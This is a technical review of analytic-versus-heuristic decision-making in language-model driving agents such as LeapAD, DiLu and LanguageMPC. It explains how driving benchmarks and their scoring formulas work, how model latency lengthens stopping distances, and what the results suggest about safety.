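# Analytic and heuristic decision-making in language-model driving agents, and its effect on safety

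## Driving agents built on language models and how they are tested

A driving agent is a program that controls a vehicle. It takes in camera images, sometimes with other sensor readings, and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. For a long time, engineers built these programs as a chain of modules that detect objects, predict their motion and plan a path. Later designs replaced the chain with one neural network that learns from recorded driving. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers turned to language models because both designs have weaknesses. Hand-written interfaces between modules fail in unusual situations, and a network that maps images directly to actions is hard to interpret and fragile where training data are sparse. A large language model has some general knowledge of roads, signs and pedestrians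 from its training text before it processes any driving data.

Reasoning with a language model is slow. Some agents, such as LeapAD (2024), therefore divide decisions between an analytic process, which reasons step by step in words, and a heuristic process, which decides quickly from learned habits or retrieved examples. Whether this division reduces collisions depends a good deal on the kind of test and the score used.

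### One decision, from camera to brake

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving*, describe LeapAD in enough detail to follow a single decision. In one example, the car is approaching a junction in a simulated town at 6.7 metres per second, about 24 km/h. The camera images go first to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The VLM lists the objects that bear on the decision: a red traffic light 21 metres ahead, and three vehicles between 32 and 48 metres away, each with its position and direction of travel.

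A general-purpose VLM lacks the driving knowledge for this job, so Ma and colleagues trained theirs further on 11,000 examples of the desired output, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The examples came from two public driving datasets and the simulator.

A language model then receives the list as text, but not the images. This second model writes a few sentences of reasoning and ends with a meta-action, a coarse command to accelerate, decelerate, keep speed or stop. Its input also includes a few solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. Here the examples were three stored scenes with red lights at 25, 29 and 37 metres, which had ended in the commands stop, decelerate and keep speed, respectively. The light in the new scene was 21 metres away, and the model gave the command to stop.

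The agent issues a meta-action twice a second, and a conventional controller operates the throttle, brake and steering. "Accelerate" and "decelerate" raise and lower the target speed by one metre per second. One feedback loop converts the gap between actual and target speed into throttle or brake. Another steers towards a point a few metres ahead on a route that the software has drawn from a detailed map. Because the language model in this design sets only the speed, it can avoid a collision by slowing down or waiting, but it has no command for swerving.

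Other agents have no hand-over between models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and produces driving actions or a path, given as future positions, steering and pedal values, or words. It often produces written reasoning too. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA that writes a short causal explanation and then generates a path of 64 points. In that paper, "meta-action" means a momentary change in speed or steering. This is a smaller unit than one of LeapAD's commands, and a single lane change includes several meta-actions.

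### Dual-process theory

The names of the two processes come from psychology. In *Dual Processes in Reasoning?* (1974), Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans studied a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Many participants picked the cards that the rule mentioned, then gave logical-sounding reasons for their choice, whether or not it was right. Wason and Evans suggested that one process had produced the choice and another the explanation. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the idea famous as System 1, which is quick and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Keith Stanovich defined the distinction more narrowly: the first type of process runs autonomously and the second requires working memory. They treated differences in speed as typical but not part of the definition.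 Ma and colleagues cite all three works and compare their agent to a learner who at first reasons about every manoeuvre and later drives by habit.

Some psychologists reject the division itself. The theory sorts mental processes into two types, one conscious, intentional, controllable and effortful, and the other the opposite. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that these properties do not reliably occur together. Skilled driving fits neither type well, because it takes little effort but is intentional and controllable. The narrower definition of Evans and Stanovich avoids part of this objection but explains less. For driving agents, the dispute is mainly a reason to be cautious about the analogy with human thinking. A large model and a small one are two separate programs whatever the human mind is like, and no theory of human reasoning can show that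 pairing them makes a car safer.

### Open-loop, closed-loop and non-reactive tests

An open-loop test compares an agent's output with a recording. The usual measure is displacement error, the average distance between the agent's planned path and the path a human driver took. This measure penalises a safe path that differs from the human's and rewards an agent for carrying on as before. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset, involve trivial straight driving. A small network that received only the car's own motion, without images, matched the best displacement errors on that dataset.

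Question-and-answer tests about traffic scenes are also open-loop, and they can poorly predict how well a model drives. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 VLMs on both question answering and closed-loop driving. MiniCPM-V-4.5 and ZwZ scored almost the same on the questions, 45.5 and 45.1 out of 100, but scored 5.4 and 0.8 when controlling a simulated car.

In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what happens next. A small steering error leaves the car in a slightly unfamiliar position, where another error is more likely, so mistakes can compound. These tests need a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves. This takes a lot of computation, and the images may not look much like real roads.

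Non-reactive simulation is a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In NAVSIM, the agent receives real camera images and plans a path for the next four seconds, which it cannot revise. A simulator then moves the car along that path while every other road user repeats its recorded movement, and NAVSIM scores the path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classes the original version as open-loop evaluation because other traffic does not react to the planned path. A second version adds synthetic follow-up images that depend on the first plan.

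### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Other traffic | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Town05 Short | Drives short routes in a computer-drawn town | Simulated | Driving score, route completion |
| CARLA Town05 Long | Drives routes of a kilometre or more in the same town | Simulated | Driving score, route completion |
| Bench2Drive | Drives 220 routes of about 150 m in CARLA | Simulated, reactive | Driving score, success rate |
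| nuPlan | Plans repeatedly for 15 s from known object positions | Recorded or reactive | Closed-loop score |
| NAVSIM | Plans one 4 s path from real images | Recorded | PDM score |
| AlpaSim | Drives in photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes | Recorded in the 2026 challenge | Scene score, or distance between incidents |

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. According to Ma and colleagues, the average Town05 Short route is 70 metres long, which takes 13 seconds to drive at 20 km/h. The Town05 tests follow the first version of CARLA's public leaderboard, which was lenient. According to *PlanT 2.0* (2025), its scenarios were overly simple, it had no penalty for driving slowly, and agents could ignore stop signs altogether.

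Bench2Drive is harder per metre driven. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues explain in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) that each route contains one safety-critical scenario, which tests merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way or obeying signs. An agent succeeds on a route only if it gets a perfect driving score. Agents may already have seen the towns in training.

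nuPlan tests planning alone. The simulator supplies the true positions of all objects, so a VLM that overlooks a cyclist in an image would not suffer for it there. NAVSIM reuses much of nuPlan's scoring. Its Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score, combines five terms, each between 0 and 1:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It falls to 0 if the car hits another road user and to 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC, drivable-area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road. TTC, time to collision, is 0 if at any moment keeping the same speed and heading would make the car hit something within a set time. EP compares the car's progress with that of a safe rule-based planner, and C is comfort. Authors usually multiply the result by 100. A safe, smooth path that makes half the possible progress scores 79, and a smooth path that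 makes full progress but has a TTC of 0 scores 58. Neither NAVSIM's score nor nuPlan's penalises running a red light or a stop sign.

The PDM score is still a clear improvement on displacement error. In *NAVSIM*'s comparison of 151 planners, the PDM score followed nuPlan's closed-loop score more closely than the displacement-based score did. *NAVSIM* also cautions that a high PDM score does not always mean a high closed-loop score, because in PDM scoring errors have no time to build up and other road users do not respond to the car.

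AlpaSim runs closed-loop tests on realistic images reconstructed from recorded drives. The reconstructions are reliable only near the path of the original recording, so the simulator keeps the car within four metres of it on either side (*Argus*, 2026). Papers use "AlpaSim score" for two different measures that cannot be compared directly. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) uses a scene score between 0 and 1, which measures progress and drops to zero after an at-fault collision or a departure from the road. *Alpamayo-R1* uses the number of kilometres between incidents, where an incident is a departure from the road or a close encounter with another road user.

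### Driving scores and collisions

For most of the agents that run in CARLA, the headline result is the driving score:

driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the percentage of the route the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks with each collision or broken rule. The organisers multiply the two for each route, then average the results over all routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies the infraction score by a fixed factor. The current rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, instead add up a coefficient for each infraction and set the infraction score to 1 / (1 + sum).

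| Infraction | Version 1.0 (factor) | Version 2.1 (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Suppose one car finishes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light. Under version 1.0 it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A second car breaks no rule and stops safely after 60% of the route, where the simulator eventually ends the run. It scores 60 × 1 = 60. Under version 2.1 the first car scores 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 47.6. The second scores 60 again, ignoring that version's penalty for driving too slowly.

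The safer car, which stops at 60% of the route without hitting anything, outscores the first car, which runs a red light and hits a vehicle. If the safer car stopped at 40% instead, it would score lower than the first car under both versions of the formula. If the first car obeyed the red light and only hit the vehicle, it would score exactly 60 under version 1.0, the same as the car that stopped at 60%. That version therefore treats a crash with another vehicle as equal to leaving two fifths of the route undriven. A driving score can rise because an agent gets further, without any fall in collisions.

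A driving system can score as well as another, or better, while hitting other vehicles more often. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared two driving networks, neither of them a language model, in towns absent from the training data. The paper's own TF++ reached a driving score of 70 and the older TCP reached 58, but TF++ hit other vehicles 0.63 times per kilometre and TCP 0.35 times. TF++ scored higher because it completed 99% of its routes, against 85% for TCP, and ran about a quarter as many stop signs. In another test by Jaeger and colleagues, two systems tied at 47, though one hit vehicles 2.45 times per kilometre and the other 1.14 times.

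Because the penalty factors multiply, an agent could also raise its score by stopping early on a long route. Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated where the expected score peaks. If infractions multiply an agent's score by a factor *I* for every kilometre it drives, and it stops after a fraction *x* of a route *L* kilometres long, its expected score is 100 × *x* × *I*^(*xL*). As the agent drives farther, *x* grows linearly but *I*^(*xL*) shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks after 1 / (−ln *I*) kilometres. For their agent, *I* was about 0.43, so the peak was at 1.2 km, on routes longer than 10 km. When they programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km, its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 with no improvement in the driving.

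Competitors had noticed this, and in March 2025 CARLA's organisers switched to the additive formula, under which driving further always raises the score if the rate of infractions stays the same. They advise against comparing scores from before and after the change. Town05 routes are much shorter, so the incentive to stop early is weaker there, but there is still a trade-off between progress and collisions.

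Newer benchmarks have the same problem in milder form. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, tested a way of choosing among candidate paths in AlpaSim. With four cameras, the mean score rose from 0.538 to 0.570, but the collision rate also rose, from 0.040 to 0.047. Over 300 runs, that is 14 collisions instead of 12, too few to show that the method is more dangerous, but there is no evidence that it reduces collisions either. The score improved because the vehicle made more progress and left the road less often. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), an entry to the AlpaSim challenge, likewise gained 0.019 in mean score from steps that mainly recovered lost progress. The challenge's leaderboard does list the distance between at-fault incidents beside the score.

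Collisions per kilometre measure safety more directly, since progress cannot offset them, but a reliable rate requires a lot of driving. An agent has to complete about fourteen average Town05 Short routes to cover one kilometre, so one chance collision can change its rate substantially. All of Bench2Drive totals about 33 km. Rates from different benchmarks are also not comparable, because a test with a planned hazard every 150 metres will produce more collisions than driving on ordinary streets.

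AlpaSim's 2026 challenge includes front and side impacts in its at-fault count but leaves out rear ones, because the surrounding cars replay a recording and cannot brake. An agent that drives more slowly than the original driver may be hit from behind by a car that would have slowed down on a real road. However, leaving out rear impacts can also miss collisions that an agent causes by braking hard for no reason.

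*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) shows how much the count of at-fault close encounters can differ from the count of all close encounters. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) improved the model's at-fault AlpaSim score from 0.27 to 0.37 and halved its departures from the road. However, its progress fell from 54% to 48%, and its close encounters, regardless of fault, became modestly more frequent. The trained model and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 had the same rate of at-fault close encounters, 11.0%, but the trained model had a higher rate of close encounters overall, 41.0% compared with 37.0%.

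## What the two processes are and why they are separated

Both processes in LeapAD are language models that write out some reasoning before they give a meta-action. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the analytic process. For the heuristic process they used Qwen1.5-1.8B, a much smaller model that ran about five times faster in their experiments.

The two processes differ in whether they can meet the car's deadline for a new command. Written reasoning does not separate them, and neither does speed alone, because a slow model becomes a fast one on a better computer. A moving car needs a new command at regular intervals. The heuristic process can supply one every time, but the analytic process does more computation than the interval allows. The analytic process can still influence the car in advance, by producing training examples, or with a delay, by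 sending guidance that the heuristic process picks up later. If the car instead has to wait for the analytic process, it continues under its previous command until the answer arrives.

### Three arrangements

In LeapAD, the analytic process, run by GPT-4, teaches the heuristic process, run by a smaller model. GPT-4 first drives the simulated car, and its decisions fill a memory bank of past scenes, on which the small model then trains. After that, the small model drives, guided by examples from the bank, and GPT-4 takes no part in decisions about the scene ahead. If the small model has an accident, GPT-4 reviews the preceding moments and adds corrected examples to the bank. Ma and colleagues suggest that a real vehicle could carry the small model and leave complex scenes to the large one in a data centre, but their experiments did not use this arrangement.

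Other designers run two models at the same time but at different rates. *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version built with GPT-3.5. Every few seconds, the language model receives a description of the traffic and picks out the vehicles that matter. It then suggests a range for acceleration and steering, and sets the priorities of a conventional controller, which drives the car between these decisions. The controller uses model predictive control. It repeatedly works out the sequence of actions with the lowest total penalty over a short period and carries out only the first. The calculation penalizes departing from the language model's suggestion, straying from the planned route, moving jerkily and getting too close to other vehicles.

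Newer systems apply a similar division to neural networks. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) changes only when each part of LMDrive, an existing language-guided agent, does its computing. The fast part must work with slightly outdated information, so its training includes information of randomly varied age. In *AutoMoT* (2026), the part that plans the path reuses stored results from the part that interprets the scene, which cut the time per planning step from 143 to 63 milliseconds.

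A third arrangement uses a single model, which either answers directly or reasons first. Hu and colleagues mention AutoVLA as an example. Nothing has to pass between two models, but a gate, which may be a rule or a small model, has to select whether the model reasons before answering.

| Arrangement | When slow reasoning happens | How it reaches the car | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow teacher, fast learner | Before driving and after accidents | Training and stored examples | No slow reasoning about the present scene |
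| Two models at different rates | Throughout the drive | Guidance for the fast model | The scene may have changed |
| One model, two ways of answering | When the gate calls for it | The model's own next command | The gate may choose wrongly, and reasoning delays the command |

A planner with a verified backup controller is divided for a different reason, though it can look much the same in a diagram. Engineers cannot prove what a large neural planner will do in every situation, but they can add a simple controller that they have proved safe under stated assumptions, and a monitor that hands over control when the planner is about to break a safety condition. Because the division is based on what has been proved, the backup would still be useful if the main planner were the faster of the two.

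LeapAD has no such guarantee in either process, which shows that a fast process is not necessarily a safety layer. The small model learns from the large model's output, so it can also learn the large model's mistakes. LanguageMPC's controller does account for the distance to other vehicles, but only as a cost that other costs can outweigh, and the language model sets that cost's weight.

### The argument for splitting

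The case for separating the two processes has four premises:

1. Step-by-step reasoning leads to better decisions in rare situations.
2. This reasoning takes too long to perform at every control step.
3. Most driving is routine and does not need it.
4. A smaller, faster model can take over what the slow one has worked out.

The premise about rare situations comes from earlier driving networks, which are fragile where training data are sparse. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the networks' inability to deduce anything beyond the patterns in their data. Sha and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, a driving network for which 30 million examples were not enough to learn a good policy. A language model might have learned from its training text that a car turning left should give way to oncoming traffic, even at a junction that appears in no driving dataset.

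Sha and colleagues found some evidence for this when they tested LanguageMPC on 25 difficult scenes in each of five categories in the SUMO traffic simulator. At junctions without traffic lights, LanguageMPC had no collisions, the same kind of controller without a language model had two, and four planners trained by reinforcement learning had seven to nine each. LanguageMPC took 42 seconds on average to get through, compared with 29 to 32 for the others, so some of the benefit may come simply from caution. Caution is a less likely explanation in the category with sudden obstacles, where LanguageMPC was as quick as the others and had three collisions, compared with seven to eleven for the others.

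The samples are small, and the simulator supplied the positions of other vehicles, so the language model did not have to find them in camera images. The result makes the premise plausible for a language model paired with a controller, but it does not show that the written reasoning caused the improvement, because the language model also changed which vehicles the controller considered and the weights in its cost function.

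The premise that most driving is routine is easier to accept. Many scenes in nuScenes are trivial, and Sha and colleagues observe that high-level driving decisions usually change slowly. However, an agent could handle every routine scene perfectly and still crash in the difficult ones. The rarity of difficult scenes is a good reason to save computation, but it is a reason to expect safety only if the agent can tell when a scene has stopped being routine.

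Only the teacher arrangement depends on passing experience to a smaller model. Ma and colleagues report that their small model could not produce appropriate driving decisions before it trained on the memory bank, so the training clearly transfers some knowledge, but it is less clear whether it transfers the right knowledge. Reasoning is supposed to be most valuable in situations without precedent, which is where a learner that relies on stored precedents will be weakest. The arrangement makes most sense for situations that are rare in ordinary driving data but similar to ones the teacher has already encountered.

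Running two models at once assumes that guidance stays valid for longer than it takes to produce. A single model with two ways of answering needs a reliable gate to choose between them. Closed-loop tests are needed to show whether reasoning prevents collisions in rare situations, whether a small model retains that benefit, and whether an agent recognises the situations that call for reasoning. The assumption about how long guidance stays valid is easier to check, starting with arithmetic.

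### The distance a car covers while a model computes

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres every second. If it cannot react until a model has finished, its total stopping distance is

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. With a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on a dry road, the braking itself takes 13.8 metres.

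| Delay | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 15.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 20.7 m |
| 2.5 s | 34.7 m | 48.5 m |
| 11 s | 152.8 m | 166.6 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. If the car brakes after half a second, it stops about four metres short, but with a delay of 2.5 seconds it reaches the pedestrian before it has begun to slow. In 11 seconds it would travel slightly farther than an average Bench2Drive route.

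The interval between decisions adds to the delay. LeapAD issues a meta-action twice a second, so if something happens just after one decision, almost half a second can pass before the next one begins. Computing that decision then takes more time.

The 2.5-second figure is roughly the average time LanguageMPC's language model took to make one decision, processing 2,000 to 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sha and colleagues reduced this to less than 1.5 seconds by adding a rule that recognises emergencies and skips part of the analysis. In that time, a car at 50 km/h still travels up to 21 metres, though the controller continues to act on the positions of other vehicles. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may still be too slow for events that unfold in less than a second.

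### SWIFT: adding delay to a closed-loop test

Most benchmark results do not reflect the effects of slow decisions. In an open-loop test, the recording is the same however long the model takes. Closed-loop tests can also leave out the delay. Under the standard Bench2Drive procedure, the simulator pauses until the agent decides, so a model that needs ten seconds gets the same score as if it had answered instantly.

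In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this protection by letting the simulated car continue with its previous throttle, brake and steering commands until each new command took effect. They ran all 220 Bench2Drive routes three times at each delay.

| Added delay | Driving score | Success rate | Successful runs out of 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard procedure) | 80.3 | 56.4% | 372 |
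| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52.1% | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 16.7% | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% | 6 |

A delay of a tenth of a second lowered the planner's score by about five points, and a delay of one second left the planner barely able to drive. The drop in score is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of less than two points at every delay.

The experiment probably overstates the harm that delay alone would do. The planner made its next decision only after the previous command had taken effect, so a longer delay also meant fewer decisions. With a delay of 1,000 milliseconds, it made one decision per second, and each took effect a second late. Wang and colleagues used the same trained network throughout, and a planner trained with a delay might perform better. The table does not show how many more crashes there were. SWIFT is not a language model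 and plans from video without reasoning in words, but a late command has the same effect on the car whatever kind of model produced it.

SWIFT runs a slow process without delaying the car. A model with two billion parameters processes the recent camera history on one graphics processor, taking 0.94 seconds per update. A smaller model on a second processor plans a path in 0.11 seconds, using the latest finished update and the current camera images. By the time the small model uses an update, the newest images in it are between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old. The planner still scored 80.3 with these older images, as long as its own commands were prompt.

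When Wang and colleagues hid the current images from the small model, the driving score fell by 10.8 points, and success in emergency-braking scenes fell from 88% to 62%. They did not retrain the model without the images, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. In the NAVSIM test, with the current images available, information up to 1.5 seconds old made almost no difference to the PDM score. *AutoMoT* likewise found that visual information a second old had only a minor effect on planning. When two models run at different rates, old background information therefore seems tolerable if the fast model sees the present scene, but late commands are much more harmful.

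### DrivingBench: reasoning models in a real car

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) measured real delays, whereas SWIFT's were artificial. Four general-purpose models, probably with no special training for driving, drove a Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot while a human driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model could request camera images, stop the car, or send a command consisting of a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 metres per second and a duration. The car kept following its current command while the model worked out the next, and braked when the current command's duration ran out.

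| Model | Median time before a command | Distance at 50 km/h in that time | Best progress on the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 68 m | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 75 m | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 174 m | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 308 m | 45% |

Only Astra reached the finish zone, on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute. Even at Astra's low speed, the car typically moved about four metres between the last image the model received and the start of its next command.

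Stale guidance is advice based on a scene that has since changed. A clearer case occurred in an earlier version of the software, in which the models sent a whole path at a time. In one test, the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path.

Some models avoided driving on old information by letting the car stop, but this caused other problems. Fable gave twelve commands and never replaced one that was still running, so the car repeatedly stood still while the model reasoned. The steering wheel took 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a change when the car was standing still, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling. In its best attempt, Fable ordered a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image. The turn was much too wide, and the human driver had to brake, which ended the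 attempt.

Astra completed the course partly by slowing down. On its second attempt it kept to speeds between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second and requested images 33 times, up from 13. At 0.8 metres per second, a vehicle travels about four metres during a 4.9-second delay. That works among cones, but a car in city traffic cannot slow to walking pace whenever its planner needs more time to compute.

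The models failed mainly because they misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on, which happened in eight of the eleven attempts, rather than because of delay. Sol was almost as quick as Astra but made the least progress, while Fable was the slowest and came second. Each model had only one trial and ran in a different company's software, so the ranking means little. The times are more informative. In 2026, leading general-purpose models at a medium reasoning setting took seconds to choose each command, and SWIFT's planner had already collapsed at a delay of one second, so the premise about time holds for reasoning of this length.

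### Making one model faster

Engineers could make a single model fast enough to do all the work instead of dividing it. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with LinkVLA, a VLA with about one billion parameters. The model describes a path with 30 points, 20 for its shape and 10 for the car's speed along it. The original version produced the points one at a time, each depending on those before it, and took 361 milliseconds. The faster version predicts where the path will end, draws a straight line there, and then corrects all the points on the line at once. This takes 48 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres.

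The faster version of LinkVLA scored 91.01 on Bench2Drive, compared with 90.66 for the slower one. The difference of 0.35 is too small to count as an improvement, since repeated runs of SWIFT on the same routes usually vary by about as much. The time saved also could not have raised the score if the simulator waited for each decision, as it does in the standard procedure. Still, LinkVLA became more than seven times faster without any loss in measured driving quality, which seriously challenges the idea that a language-based model must be too slow to drive.

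The 48 milliseconds do not include the time LinkVLA takes to write a short explanation before it produces the path. Wang and colleagues left this out because it varies from scene to scene, but it can be roughly estimated from their other figures. Producing the points one by one took 313 milliseconds longer than the two-step method, or about 11 milliseconds for each extra step. If a token of text takes as long as a point, an explanation of 50 tokens would add more than half a second, which is in the range where SWIFT's score fell by 30 points.

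LinkVLA therefore weakens the case for a separate fast model that only draws the path, but it has little effect on the case for separating lengthy reasoning from control. That second case is stronger the more reasoning a driving decision needs. If one short sentence is enough, faster hardware may soon make the split unnecessary, but a faster way of drawing paths will not help much when a decision needs thousands of tokens, as in LanguageMPC.

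A driving system can also leave out the slow process altogether. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* acknowledges that driving networks with no language component remain strong competitors in CARLA, so language guidance has to improve driving enough to justify the delay it adds. SWIFT's score of 80.3 is further evidence that a planner can do fairly well without reasoning in words. LinkVLA scored higher, but the two systems differ in so many ways that the gap is only weak evidence about the value of language.

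Separating the two processes can also have advantages that do not depend on speed. Hu and colleagues note that a separate planner can enforce physical limits and safety constraints on whatever the language model proposes. This advantage requires a fast process with explicit constraints, which a second, smaller language model that has only learned to imitate the first does not provide.

### The comparison with human drivers

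Ma and colleagues compare LeapAD to a learner driver, and the comparison fits well with the order in which the system acquires its skills. It starts with reasoning that takes a lot of computation, then uses the results to form a habit that takes less. Accidents lead to further corrections, much as people keep learning from accidents after they get their licence.

The resemblance is weaker once the car is moving. LeapAD's "habit" is a language model that uses retrieved examples and writes a paragraph of reasoning before each command. By Evans and Stanovich's working-memory criterion, this looks more like fast analytic thinking than an automatic reaction. The closest thing to muscle memory in LeapAD is the conventional controller that works the pedals and steering, which engineers wrote and tuned and which learns nothing from the analytic process.

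People can also switch from habit to deliberate thought in the middle of a drive. A driver who sees a police officer waving traffic through a red light can slow down and work out what to do. In LeapAD, the analytic process runs only after an accident, so it can help the agent only when a similar scene comes up later. Designs that run two models at once, or that let one model choose when to reason, are closer to human drivers in this respect.

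With practice, human drivers improve their judgement and also learn where to look and which movements matter. LeapAD's reflection process corrects only its decisions. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that the vision-language model, which describes the scene, takes no part in this process. If that model leaves a cyclist out of its description, better reasoning about the description will not correct the omission. LeapAD also works from single images, whereas a person sees how the scene has been changing.

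Identifying a mistake does not always change what a model does next. After each failed attempt in DrivingBench, Ramabadran and colleagues asked the model what had gone wrong, and its answers were largely accurate. Grok concluded that it should send each command before the previous one ran out, but on its next attempt it sent every command too late. Sol decided to ignore the colour of the cones but ended up in the same place as before. LeapAD stores a corrected decision for the specific scene, which its small driving model can retrieve in similar scenes, so it does not rely on that model to act on a general lesson.

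## The analytic process: slow reasoning that builds up driving experience

LeapAD's small model learns to drive from GPT-4's records of past scenes, so its driving depends partly on how accurate those records are. A record can be wrong because the scene description left something out or because GPT-4 reasoned badly about the scene.

### DiLu, the forerunner

Several of LeapAD's designers had already tried storing a language model's reasoning in this way in *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023). DiLu connected a language model to Highway-env, a simple simulator of motorway traffic. Once a second, the model chose to accelerate, keep its speed, slow down or change lanes to the left or right. A drive succeeded if the car went 30 seconds without a collision.

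DiLu's software took the position, speed and acceleration of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, without cameras, and wrote them out as text. GPT-3.5 received this text along with a few similar scenes from DiLu's memory, reasoned step by step and picked an action. The memory began with five scenes for which the researchers had written the correct reasoning by hand, a stage they compare to driving school.

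After that, the agent filled the memory itself. When a drive ended safely, it stored a few decisions from that drive unchanged. When a drive ended in a crash, GPT-4 received the scene and the faulty reasoning, then explained the error, corrected the decision and suggested how to avoid similar errors.

Without any memory, the car typically crashed within five seconds. With 40 stored scenes, the median drive lasted more than 25 seconds. These are seconds of simulated time, since the simulation paused for the five to ten seconds it took to compute each decision.

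Wen and colleagues also compared records of safe driving with corrected mistakes. With only the 20 initial scenes stored, the median drive lasted 10 seconds. Adding 12 records of safe driving raised this to 24.5 seconds, while adding 6 corrected mistakes instead raised it to 21.5. Adding both also gave a median of 24.5 seconds, though the worst drive improved slightly. Corrections seem to help, but the safe records helped at least as much in this small test, which included twice as many of them.

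One of the published corrections is flawed. The car was travelling at 19.34 metres per second, and a vehicle in the lane to its right was 0.34 metres further along the road, moving at 17.82 metres per second. GPT-3.5 judged the distance appropriate, changed lanes and hit the vehicle. In its correction, GPT-4 divided the 0.34 metres by the difference in speed, calculated that a collision was 0.22 seconds away, and concluded that the car should have slowed down in its own lane.

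The new decision was sensible, but the calculation left out the main danger. Cars are several metres long, so these two were side by side, and changing lanes would have caused a crash whatever their speeds. If the other vehicle had been slightly faster, the same calculation would have shown a growing gap and no danger. The memory now contained a good decision paired with reasoning that could fail in a very similar scene.

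### Describing the scene from camera images

LeapAD has to obtain its descriptions from camera images, and it uses the VLM Qwen-VL-7B to do this. The VLM reports only critical objects, meaning those that may affect the next decision. For each one, it gives the category, the position (including a box in the image, the lane and the distance from the car), the direction of movement and the reason the object matters. A stop sign on the right, for example, matters because the car has to stop at the junction.

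Of the 11,000 training examples, 6,000 came from Rank2Tell and DriveLM, two public datasets of real road scenes with questions and answers about them. The questions first cover which objects are important and where they are, then details such as how they move and why they are important. The other 5,000 came from seven CARLA towns, excluding Town05, where most of the later tests took place. Training took about 26 hours on eight graphics processors.

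Ma and colleagues labelled the CARLA images with automatic rules, which apply to objects in front of the car or to its left or right:

| Object | When it counts as critical |
|---|---|
| Vehicle or cyclist | Within 20 m, or less than 60 m away in the car's own lane |
| Pedestrian | Within 40 m |
| Traffic light | When it controls the car's direction of travel |
| Stop sign | Whenever it is in view |

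These rules make labelling easy, but they use distance and ignore speed. A parked car 19 metres away counts as critical, while a car approaching from a side street does not count until it is within 20 metres. At 50 km/h, the approaching car would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, enough time for LeapAD to make two or three decisions.

Because LeapAD uses single images, its descriptions give a vehicle's direction of movement but not its speed. In one failure that Ma and colleagues describe, the car approached a yellow light with no information about how long it had been yellow. The agent cautiously slowed, crept over the stop line and was still crossing when the light turned red. It then commanded a stop, but CARLA had already counted a red-light violation.

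In another failure, the VLM did not report a car at the left rear, which was at the edge of the cameras' view. Other vehicles in CARLA do not give way to the agent, and the car and the agent collided.

*LeapVAD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the successor to LeapAD, corrects some of these weaknesses. It trains the VLM on sequences of images as well as images from single moments, so that the VLM can report each object's speed and whether its motion is changing. The decision-making model also receives navigation instructions, and its meta-actions cover steering as well as speed. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, now runs the analytic process.

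The descriptions are still unreliable. In LeapVAD's CARLA test, about half of the objects the VLM reported were correct (51% precision), and it missed slightly more than half of the critical objects (47% recall).

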